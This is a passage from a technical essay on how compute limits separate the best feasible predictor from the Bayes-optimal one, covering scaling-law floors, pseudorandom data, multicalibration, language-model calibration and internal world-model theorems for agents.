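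| Misspecification error | The difference between the source and what the algorithm would learn from infinite data |
| Estimation error | Too little data so far |
| Inferential error | Predictions worse than an exact Bayesian would make from the same weights |

More data removes the estimation error. A larger network can reduce the misspecification error, but the theorem does not guarantee that it falls to zero. Jeon and Van Roy assume away the inferential error in the rest of their analysis because they know of no adequate way to study it. If some misspecification or inferential error persists at every size tested, the fitted value of $E$ includes it.

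The seed records make this concrete. Suppose that 1% of the bits in a dataset come from records with fresh 128-bit seeds, that the rest is text, and that for the text alone the usual reading is right. The loss per bit on text follows the Chinchilla formula with a floor of $E_0$, the entropy of the text, while the loss on the records stays at 1 bit per bit for every feasible network. The average is

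$$0.99\left(E_0+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}\right)+0.01\times1.$$

The fitted floor is then $0.99E_0+0.01$. But the records have only $128/1{,}024=0.125$ bits of entropy per bit, so the true entropy is $0.99E_0+0.00125$. The fitted floor is therefore 0.00875 bits per bit above the true entropy, even if the fit is perfect.

If one percent of the training data is ciphertext and a token averages four characters of eight bits each, the excess is 0.28 bits per token, or 0.19 nats, which is more than $E$ changed between 2022 and 2024. One percent is a high estimate for ordinary training data. At a tenth of a percent, the excess would be 0.019 nats, which is less than the standard error of the 2024 estimate. Adding an exponent to the formula changed $E$ by 0.6 nats on Meta's runs, so we can't tell from a loss curve whether $E$ includes a gap of this size.

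$E$ isn't a strict limit on larger networks either. A lookup table of all $2^{128}$ seeds would bring the loss on the records down to their entropy, but no feasible run would show any sign of this drop. Less extreme cases could matter in practice. The parity experiments showed that a network's loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. If some part of language behaves like this, a fit to small runs would include in $E$ some loss that larger runs could remove.

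### Images with a known floor

To measure how much of a floor is entropy, researchers need data whose entropy they can calculate. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues made such data in *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) with normalizing flows, networks that can generate images and calculate the exact probability of any image. They trained a separate flow on each class of image, such as cats or dogs, and used the flows to generate new labelled images. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of each label for any image. The true floor was 0.012 nats for images of animals in three classes, and 0.10 nats for small images based on the much larger ImageNet collection.

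They trained a ResNet, an older type of image network, and a vision transformer on the animal pictures, and measured the excess loss:

| Training images | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss of the ResNet | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Excess loss of the vision transformer | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

The vision transformer's total loss, including the true floor, is about 0.13 nats at both 10,000 and 40,000 images. A floor fitted to its loss curve would probably be near that value, ten times the true floor. Lack of computation can't explain the excess loss, because computing the exact answer by running the three flows takes little computation. The excess reflects the training method and the amount of data, since the transformer started from random weights and vision transformers usually need pretraining on a larger dataset.

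On the ImageNet pictures, excess loss fell so slowly that one could easily mistake it for part of the floor. Excluding one small network whose loss rose and fell erratically, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.003 to 0.027, so ten times as much data would reduce the excess by at most about 6%. These results are for images that the flows generated, and real photographs may have a different floor.

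### Model networks with a known optimum

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) compares trained networks with the best possible learner for a fixed amount of data. A "teacher" network with one hidden layer labels random inputs, with some noise, and a "student" has to learn the teacher's function from $n$ examples. The Bayes-optimal student knows the teacher's design but not its hidden weights, and averages over all the weights that could have produced the data. Error here means mean squared error.

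The teacher's hidden units, or features, differ in strength. With few examples, even the Bayes-optimal student can detect only the strongest, and it learns the others one by one as $n$ grows. If it can detect $k_c$ features and each input has $d$ numbers, its error is roughly proportional to $k_c d/n$. If the strength of feature $i$ is proportional to $1/i$, four times as much data doubles the number of detectable features and halves the error. Once the student has detected every feature, four times as much data cuts the error to a quarter.

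Students trained with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, followed the same two rates if their width was close to $k_c$. Wider students did worse because they fitted noise. Even with a lot of data, the trained students missed about 5% of the features, all among the weakest, and their error began to fall more slowly than the optimal error. Nguyen and Barbier can't tell whether better training would fix this or whether no efficient algorithm could. They expect even the best efficient algorithm to leave some gap, because a closely related problem seems to need more data when computation is limited. Their formulas agree with simulations but rest on unproved assumptions from statistical physics.

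The trained students' results show that a network's error can fall at the optimal rate over a wide range and still stay above the optimum. A method can also match the optimum over one range and fall short of it over another. In *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová studied data labelled by deep networks with random weights. Their calculations indicate that when the number of examples is proportional to the number of input variables, ridge regression, a simple linear method, reaches the Bayes-optimal error if its regularization strength is well chosen. When the number of examples grows with the square of the number of input variables, linear regression falls short of the optimum, while networks trained by gradient descent learn the function almost perfectly.

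## Guarantees that the best bounded predictor does satisfy

The best compute-bounded predictor can be far from the Bayes-optimal one, but its errors can't follow a pattern that another predictor within the same compute limit could detect and correct. This alone implies several useful properties, including forms of calibration.

### Correcting a predictor with a test

Suppose a predictor gives probability $q(x)$ that an outcome $y$ will be 1 and not 0. Let $c$ be a test, by which we mean any function of $x$ and $q(x)$ with values between $-1$ and 1. The correlation between the test and the predictor's errors is

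$$\beta=\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(y-q)\big].$$

If we add $t$ times the test to the prediction, the expected squared loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-q-tc)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-q)^2\big]-2t\beta+t^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2].$$

Since $c^2$ is at most 1, choosing $t=\beta$ lowers the loss by at least $\beta^2$. Some of the new predictions may fall below 0 or above 1, and moving those to the nearer of the two values lowers the loss further. So if the permitted class of predictors contains the corrected one, its lowest-loss member has $\beta=0$, and any member within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss has $|\beta|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$.

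For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a fifth of all days, and it rains on only 60% of those days. The test $c$ is 1 on those days and 0 on all others, so $\beta=0.2\times(-0.1)=-0.02$. With $t=\beta$, the forecast for those days falls to 68% and the average loss falls by 0.00072. The best choice is $t=\beta/\mathbb{E}[c^2]=-0.1$, which lowers the forecast to 60% and reduces the average loss by 0.002.

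*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the argument also works for log loss. Adding a suitable multiple of the test to the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, lowers the loss by at least $2.9\beta^2$ bits. In the rain example, the full correction lowers it by 0.0065 bits per day.

### Calibration and multicalibration

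A predictor is calibrated if, for every $v$, the outcome is 1 in a fraction $v$ of the cases where it predicts $v$. Calibration is the condition $\beta=0$ for all tests that depend only on the prediction.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stronger condition, multicalibration, in 2018 as a standard of fairness. It requires calibration within many groups as well as overall. In the version that Błasiok and colleagues use, a predictor is multicalibrated against a set of tests, with error $\gamma$, if

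$$\big|\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,q(x))\,(y-q(x))\big]\big|\le\gamma$$

for every test $c$ in the set. Multiaccuracy is the same condition for tests that use $x$ but not the prediction. If it rains on half of winter days and a tenth of summer days, and each season lasts half the year, the constant 30% forecast fails even multiaccuracy. A test that is 1 in winter and 0 in summer has $\beta=0.5\times0.2=0.1$.

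The guarantee is weak for small groups. With $\gamma=0.01$, the average prediction can be wrong by at most 2 percentage points for a group with half of all cases, but by up to 20 for a group with 5% of the cases.

### Real and simulated outcomes

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, express these conditions as a comparison between real outcomes and simulated ones. To simulate an outcome for case $x$, toss a coin that lands on 1 with probability $q(x)$. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every test $A$ in a given set accepts real pairs $(x,y)$ and simulated pairs with nearly the same probability. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the difference between the two probabilities is

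$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(A(x,1)-A(x,0)\big)\,(y-q(x))\big],$$

which is again a correlation between a test and the predictor's errors.

Dwork and colleagues give the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. If the board sees only patients' files and outcomes, passing its tests is equivalent to multiaccuracy. If it also sees the prediction for each patient, passing is equivalent to multicalibration. In both cases, a predictor of size proportional to $s/\varepsilon^2$ can pass every test of size $s$ with error $\varepsilon$.

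The board might also ask for predictions about patients of its own choosing, or read the program's code. Passing these audits can take a much larger predictor. Under plausible assumptions, its size can't be polynomial in both the size of the tests and $1/\varepsilon$. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs should be able to query them rather than having to rely on past predictions.

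### Simulating a function that is too hard to compute

A predictor can pass all of a given set of tests even when the true answers are extremely hard to compute. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that for any function $g$ with values between 0 and 1, and any set of tests, there is a simple function $h$ that satisfies

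$$\big|\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))\big]\big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every test $c$. The complexity of $h$ depends on the tests and on $\varepsilon$, but not on $g$.

One of their two proofs repeats the correction described above. It starts with $h=1/2$, whose mean squared distance from $g$ is at most 1/4. As long as some test has a correlation above $\varepsilon$ with the errors, the proof uses that test to correct $h$. Each correction reduces the distance by at least $\varepsilon^2$, so the process must stop within $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, or 2,500 for $\varepsilon=0.01$.

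The function $h$ may still be wrong on most inputs, because the theorem guarantees only that no test in the set can distinguish the inputs where $h$ is too high from those where it is too low. But if $g$ takes only the values 0 and 1, no test in the set can approximate $g$ with much less than half the average error of $h$.

Since $h$ combines many tests, it is larger than any of them, and Trevisan and colleagues show that in general it must be. For every size $s$, there is a function that no circuit of size $s$ approximates well but a moderately larger circuit computes exactly. If we use that larger circuit as the test, every simulator of size $s$ fails. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) state in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that the condition in the 2009 theorem is equivalent to multiaccuracy.

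But if we can choose a simulator's size to suit the target, it can pass tests far larger than itself. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that for every yes/no function of $n$ bits, there is a size $s$ at which some simulator passes all tests of size up to $s^{100}$, with an error of at most 0.1. Consider predictors of size $s$, $s^{100}$, $s^{10{,}000}$ and so on. The lowest possible loss can't fall noticeably at every jump, because it would soon be below zero. Where it hardly falls, even a vastly larger test can't usefully correct the predictor. The theorem has no direct practical use, because it only guarantees that $s$ is at most $n^{10^{300}}$.

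### Minimising loss over networks of one size

Ordinary training minimises a loss without using an explicit set of tests. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for most sizes of network, minimising the loss is enough to pass such tests. Their networks have $n$ ReLU units, and each test can be computed by a network with $k$ units. Correcting a predictor with a test adds $k$ units for the test and two more to keep the result between 0 and 1, so the corrected network slightly exceeds the $n$ units allowed.

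A network of $n$ units whose squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable at that size is multicalibrated against all $k$-unit tests, with error at most $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, unless $k+2$ extra units would lower the best achievable loss by more than $\alpha$. There are at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ such exceptional sizes, because the best squared loss never rises with $n$ and always lies between 0 and 1. The theorem holds even if every network of size $n$ is far from the true probabilities.

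For tests with 1,000 units and an error of 0.01, there may be up to about 10 million unlucky sizes. If we choose a size at random from the first billion, the chance of an unlucky one is at most about 1%. Adding a penalty of $\alpha/(k+2)$ per unit to the loss removes the problem, because a network then grows whenever a correction lowers the loss by more than the penalty for the added units. Błasiok and colleagues show that the number of unlucky sizes can be about as large as the bound allows for a simpler class, functions that depend on only $n$ of their input bits.

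They also stress that the theorem concerns networks with nearly the lowest loss, and doesn't show that gradient descent finds one. Gradient descent doesn't find one for hidden parities, for example. When it fails to learn the parity of 20 out of 100 bits, the network gives even odds on every input. Those predictions are calibrated, but a test with about 20 units can compute the parity as $+1$ or $-1$, and its correlation with the network's errors is 1/2, the largest possible. The reachable optimum can therefore lack a property that the compute-bounded optimum has.

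### Polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy's optimal polynomial-time estimators, where they exist, have no unlucky sizes, because running an efficient predictor and then an efficient test still takes polynomial time. If the squared error of such an estimator $P$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the correlation between its errors and any efficient function of the question and the estimate is at most about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Kosoy calls this property orthogonality, by analogy with the geometric fact that the line from a point to the nearest point on a plane is perpendicular to the plane.

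Orthogonality also implies optimality. For any efficient rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Q-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(P-y)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(Q-P)^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}[(Q-P)(P-y)].$$

The last term is nearly zero because $Q-P$ is itself efficient to compute, so $Q$ can't have a noticeably lower error than $P$.

The estimator is therefore calibrated to within an explicit margin. If it gives probabilities between $a$ and $b$ on a share $r$ of the questions, the frequency of "yes" among those questions is between $a-\sqrt{\varepsilon/r}$ and $b+\sqrt{\varepsilon/r}$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $r$ is 1%, the margin is one percentage point.

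### From the next token to longer passages

Cao and Vempala extend the argument to tests for distinguishing the model's next $k$ tokens after a real piece of text from the true next $k$ tokens. If such a test has advantage $a$, some correction to the model lowers its loss by at least $a^2/(4k)$ nats per token. For an advantage of 0.1 over ten tokens, the reduction is at least 0.00025 nats per token.

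They then prove a theorem for recurrent networks that is similar to the one about unlucky sizes. If we choose the model's size at random from a large enough range and minimise next-token loss, then with probability at least 0.9 the model passes, up to a small error, every $k$-token test that a recurrent network of a given size and running time can compute. The model's size doesn't need to grow with document length.

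However, the model may have to run for a very long time, because to correct the next token it has to consider every possible continuation and the test's result on it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of ten, there are about $10^{47}$ continuations. Cao and Vempala think such running times are unavoidable for some data, such as numbers followed by their prime factors. The same is true of the 1,024-bit records if each is followed by its seed, because an efficient test can check the seed but no efficient predictor can produce it. The best efficient next-token predictor therefore fails an efficient test on a longer passage.

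### Always predicting one half

These guarantees can imply little, as the records with fresh seeds also show. On these records, no feasible test can correlate with the errors of a predictor that gives every bit probability 1/2, because a secure generator passes the next-bit test. The constant prediction is therefore calibrated, as well as multicalibrated and outcome indistinguishable against every feasible test.

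Yet the bounded predictor has 896 bits of excess loss per record, and it differs by nearly 1/2 from the Bayes-optimal prediction on about seven-eighths of the bits. A test that searched all $2^{128}$ seeds would have a correlation of nearly 1/2 with these errors. The guarantees rule out only errors that the permitted tests can detect, and they don't limit how far the predictor can be from the Bayes-optimal one.

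### Calibration of language models

Multicalibration becomes very demanding for a next-token predictor, which chooses among tens of thousands of outcomes. Hu and Vadhan prove that the complexity of a multicalibrated predictor may have to grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Their theorem on pseudoentropy requires only multiaccuracy and a restricted form of calibration, which are much less demanding. Researchers who test language models also usually measure a restricted form of calibration, such as whether the model's confidence in its top answer matches how often that answer is right.

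Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured this for answers of any length. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. In a calibrated model, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on questions in mathematics and general knowledge, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters:

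| Model | Direct answers | Mathematics with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| After further training as an assistant | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

For the pretrained models that answered directly, calibration had no visible relation to accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. So a model can be well calibrated while still far from Bayes-optimal.

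Training on rewards removes the pressure towards calibration. Suppose one answer to a question is right with probability 60%, and a model earns a point for each correct answer. The expected reward is highest if the model always gives that answer, which makes its measured confidence 100%. Expected log loss is lowest if the model assigns that answer a probability of 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were both trained with log loss. Both were better calibrated than a third version that had also been through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a second reward during reinforcement learning, meant to make a model's sampled answers agree with each other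 more when they are correct than when they are wrong.

These results cover only one restricted kind of calibration, averaged over each set of questions. A model could be calibrated in this sense while being overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history. In 2023 Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiment that measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. The models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

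### Where the correction isn't available

All these guarantees require the corrected predictor to be in the permitted class, or close to it. Logistic regression, for example, converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and a correction that depends on the prediction usually produces something that is no longer a logistic model. The logistic model with the lowest loss may therefore not even be calibrated.

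A strict compute limit causes a similar problem, because a predictor that uses all of its permitted time has none left to run a test. In a network with a fixed number of layers, a test that uses only the input can run in parallel with the predictor, but a test that uses the prediction may need extra layers.

Written reasoning seems to be a practical example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a language model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when its log loss can't be lowered by adjusting the probability of its favoured answer based only on its confidence in that answer. But the model produces one token at a time, so to make the adjustment it must estimate its confidence in the final answer before writing the first token. This is easy if the question is the capital of France, but hard if the model can reach the answer only after many steps. On school mathematics, the pretrained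 models' most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

To test this explanation, they added a small set of trainable weights to models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained those weights to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

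## Whether internal-model theorems hold for compute-bounded agents

According to several theorems, an agent that does well enough must contain a model of its environment. If these theorems apply to neural networks, we can infer something about a network's internals from its performance. But most of them assume that the agent does as well as possible, or nearly so, by a standard that ignores how much computation the agent needs. On the records with fresh seeds, the best feasible predictor falls 896 bits short of that standard.

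### The good regulator theorem and its repair

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that takes an action $R$ when a system is in state $S$. The action and the state determine an outcome $Z$, and a successful regulator makes the entropy of $Z$ as low as possible. The theorem states that the simplest successful regulator chooses its action as a function of the state, $R=h(S)$.

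To see why, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses randomly between actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is more common across all states would lower the entropy of $Z$. The actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can always choose the same one without raising the entropy.

Conant and Ashby call the function $h$ a model of the system, but the sense is very weak. If a cellar stays at the same temperature whatever the weather, a heater that is always off counts as a model of it, because the heater's constant setting is still a function of the weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator responds to the true state, and it counts a regulator as successful even if it reliably produces a terrible outcome. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome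 to be partly random, even when the state and action are known.

This theorem still holds when computation is limited because its conclusion is weak. If a feasible regulator uses random bits, some fixed choice of those bits gives an outcome with no more entropy than the randomized regulator does, since the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of the distributions in it. The regulator with fixed bits takes no longer to run, and its action is a function of the state.

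John Wentworth proved a stronger result in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The regulator first receives data $X$ about the system and stores a summary $M$. It then receives more data $Y$ and chooses an action using only $M$ and $Y$. The theorem has four premises:

- The regulator maximises expected utility.
- The data arrive in two stages, so the regulator must store whatever it needs from $X$.
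- $M$ contains as little information as possible without making any decision worse.
- $Y$ can set many different tasks. If two values of $X$ imply different probabilities for the system's state, then for some value of $Y$ they also require different actions.

Under these premises, $M$ is equivalent to the posterior distribution of the state given $X$. If two values of $X$ give the same posterior, they have the same best actions for each $Y$, so distinguishing them would waste storage. If they give different posteriors, some $Y$ requires different actions, so $M$ must distinguish them.

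For the coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.68 after one head and 0.765 after two. Suppose $Y$ is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss is heads. At 70 cents, the regulator should refuse the ticket after one head but buy it after two, so $M$ must distinguish the two cases. If every ticket cost 50 cents, $M$ would only need to record which side was more likely.

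After 200 bits of a record, the posterior almost always identifies a single seed, so an optimal regulator's summary must identify it too. An efficient regulator can't satisfy the first premise. When it bets on later bits, no summary it can compute and use gives it a noticeable advantage over storing nothing from those 200 bits.

### What an optimal predictor must remember

A similar theorem applies to sequence prediction. If we group all pasts that give the same probabilities for the entire future, the group a past belongs to is its minimal sufficient summary, which contains everything in the past that helps with prediction and nothing else. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, which implies that a recurrent network must store this information to predict each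 next token as well as possible.

Their first example is a source that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, which a predictor starts reading at an unknown point. After "01", the next token is the random bit. After "10", the 0 could be either the random bit or the start of a new cycle, so the next token is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both pasts give the same prediction for the next token, but if that token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 if the past was "01" and 1 if it was "10". A network that stored the same summary for both pasts could do no better than even odds, so its loss on that later token would average at least 1 bit instead of zero.

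The general proof follows the same pattern. If two pasts give different probabilities for the future, the correct next-token probabilities must differ after some continuation. A network whose memory was the same for both pasts would make the same prediction after that continuation and be wrong in at least one case.

The theorem requires the network to have no access to the past except through its memory. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues treat the extension to transformers as a hypothesis. The theorem also assumes optimal prediction. After 200 bits of a record, an optimal predictor's memory must distinguish about $2^{128}$ groups of pasts, while an efficient predictor that gives even odds needs to store only its position in the record.

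The correction argument for calibration gives the weaker requirement that the best bounded predictor use every feature of the past that could noticeably lower its loss within the compute limit.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained transformers contain such summaries. They used hidden Markov models as data sources, for which the summary is a belief state, the probabilities that the source is in each of its hidden states. Their main source has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

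The transformer had four layers and represented each token by 64 numbers. A linear map from the final layer's 64 numbers to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal. The fit improved during training, and a map fitted to a fifth of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, a newly fitted linear map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting method.

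In a second source, every third bit shows whether the two random bits before it differ. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). The network therefore kept information that was useful only for later predictions. This information was spread over several layers and could not be read from the final layer alone.

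These experiments found representations of belief states but didn't show how the network computes them. An exact update multiplies the previous belief by a matrix for the new token, so it has to proceed one token at a time. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention uses a parallel approximation in one-layer transformers. It starts with the probabilities before any tokens and adds a separate correction for each token:

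$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The feed-forward network then bends the result into nearly the correct shape.

For example, in one of their sources the hidden state stays the same 70% of the time and changes to each of the other two 15% of the time. It then emits its own token 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. We can calculate the probability of the state that matches token A by both methods:

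| Tokens so far | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| AAA | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A long run of As | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum gives repeated evidence too much weight because it doesn't correct for the overlap between consecutive tokens. In the trained network, attention to earlier tokens decayed at the rate the formula predicts.

If the hidden state switches to each of the other two with probability greater than one third, the corrections must alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one attention head represented the belief states incompletely and predicted worse. Adding a second head solved the problem. The architecture can therefore determine which model a network forms, even for a source with only three hidden states.

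We can't tell from these experiments, or from the earlier tests on tractable mixtures, which optimum a network approaches. Shai and colleagues expect belief states for board games and natural language to have more dimensions than the network has available, so the network would have to compress them.

### Agents that adapt to interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem about agents that cope with changes to their environment. They describe the environment by a causal Bayesian network, whose arrows show which variables influence which. The network also gives the probabilities that result when someone intervenes to change a variable. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision that doesn't affect the environment. It is told which intervention has occurred, and must make good decisions after any intervention in a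 large class, which includes random mixtures of interventions.

The agent's regret $\delta$ is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best policy's in the altered environment. If the regret is always zero, the agent's decisions determine the causal arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences utility. The theorem excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments and requires that the best decision depend on the environment. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

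The proof relies on finding the interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether an event with unknown probability $p$ happens. An intervention that prevents the event with probability $q$ lowers the event's probability to $(1-q)p$, and an optimal agent changes its guess when this falls below 1/2. If the change comes at $q=0.375$, then $p=0.5/0.625=0.8$. With a regret of up to 0.02, the agent could change its guess at any probability between 0.49 and 0.51, so our estimate of $p$ could be wrong by about 0.016. To test whether another variable influences the event, we can set that variable to different values and see whether the agent changes its guess at a different $q$.

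### Agents that pursue long goals

In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*, the environment stays the same and the agent's goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, and always sees the current state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must satisfy

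$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{agent})\ge(1-\delta)\max_{\pi}\Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi),$$

where the maximum is over all policies $\pi$. Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

We extract the estimate by repeatedly offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to return to $s$ and take action $a$ a fixed number of times. One succeeds if at most $r$ of these trials lead to $s'$, and the other succeeds if more than $r$ do. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals. As we raise $r$ from zero, an optimal agent switches goals when $r$ reaches the median number of transitions to $s'$. If the transition probability $P$ is 0.7 and there are 100 trials, it switches at $r=70$, which gives an estimate of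 0.7.

An agent that fails often can still reveal a good deal about the transition probabilities. With $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.5$ and $n=101$, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. But for a transition with a probability of 0.001 and the same $\delta$ and $n$, the bound is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes also needs no such model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that this agent's choices reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities.

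The experiments tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records let them achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. Even so, the average error of the recovered models fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret was at most 4%.

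*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2. The extension also covers agents that see only part of the state, but the goals must still refer to the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent doesn't need to model the underlying world.

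Cifuentes also simplified the goals for deterministic agents to a choice between aiming for several successes in a row and aiming for several failures in a row. For example, suppose an optimal agent prefers aiming for three failures in a row to aiming for one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. The probability of success must then be between 0.276 and 0.318. With goals of depth proportional to $n$, the error shrinks as $(\log n)/n$.

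### Two worlds that no efficient agent can tell apart

Both theorems that Richens co-wrote allow some regret, but they measure it against the best policy of any kind, however much computation that policy takes. The following argument applies the papers' definitions to the records with fresh seeds, but doesn't come from the papers themselves.

Consider two worlds in which a machine tosses a coin and records the results in groups of 1,024. In one world the coin is truly random. In the other, a secure generator produces each record from a fresh 128-bit seed. The agent calls heads or tails before each toss. The state is the record so far, and the agent starts with 200 results already recorded. We can check the premises of the 2025 theorem in the pseudorandom world:

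| Premise | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Finite states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities | Yes |
| Every possible state can be reached from every other | Yes, though the same 200 tosses recur only once in about $2^{128}$ records |
| The agent sees the state | Yes |
| The agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best of all policies, for some $\delta$ below 1 | Not for any efficient deterministic agent |

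The first 200 results almost always determine the next one, so an unbounded policy can predict it correctly. An efficient agent is right about half the time. If it is deterministic, it has no chance of success on about half of the starting records, so $\delta=1$ there and the theorem gives no bound on the error. An agent that guesses at random has $\delta=1/2$, just outside the range that Cifuentes allows. Cifuentes points out that such an agent could respond to every choice in the extraction procedure with even odds and reveal nothing.

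The theorem remains true. If an efficient agent satisfied its premises in the pseudorandom world, we could extract the probability of the next toss from the agent's choices and use it to predict the generator's output. The extraction needs only a modest number of queries, so this would be an efficient attack on the generator. The theorem therefore implies that no efficient agent can satisfy its premises in this world.

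Other efficient tests of the agent's behaviour would also fail to reveal the rule. Running the agent and the test together is itself an efficient test of the coin, so any efficient measurement of the agent's behaviour has almost the same average in both worlds. This holds even if the agent learned from data in the world where we test it. An engineer could have built the generator's code into the agent, but the code would then be present in both worlds.

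If someone intervenes to set the seed and tells the agent its value, the agent can run the generator and predict every toss correctly, which shows that it knows how a seed produces a record. Its regret is still about 1/2 when nobody intervenes, so Richens and Everitt's bound for small regret doesn't apply. But an efficient agent can evidently know how a cause produces its effects without being able to infer the cause from them.

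Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that agents can have low regret on long goals only in "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and plan with them.

### Comparing the agent with the best feasible policy

A useful result survives if we measure the agent against the best feasible policy instead. This argument, too, is not from the papers on world models. Suppose the agent sees some data $x$ and then a price $c$, chosen at random between 0 and 1, for a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens. Let $q(x)$ be the share of prices at which the agent would buy, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent buys whenever the price is below $q$, its average profit is

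$$\int_0^{q}(y-c)\,dc=\tfrac12\big[y^2-(y-q)^2\big].$$

The agent would earn no more by buying at a different set of prices that makes up the same share. So if the agent's expected profit is within $\delta$ of the best feasible policy's, the squared error of $q$ is within $2\delta$ of the best feasible predictor's. We can estimate $q$ by offering the agent many prices. An agent that bets nearly as well as the best feasible agent therefore contains a probability estimate nearly as accurate as the best feasible one.

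In the pseudorandom world, that estimate is about 1/2 for every toss, which is as good as any feasible estimate but usually far from the true probability. The recovered model describes what a feasible agent can predict, but it may not describe how the environment works.

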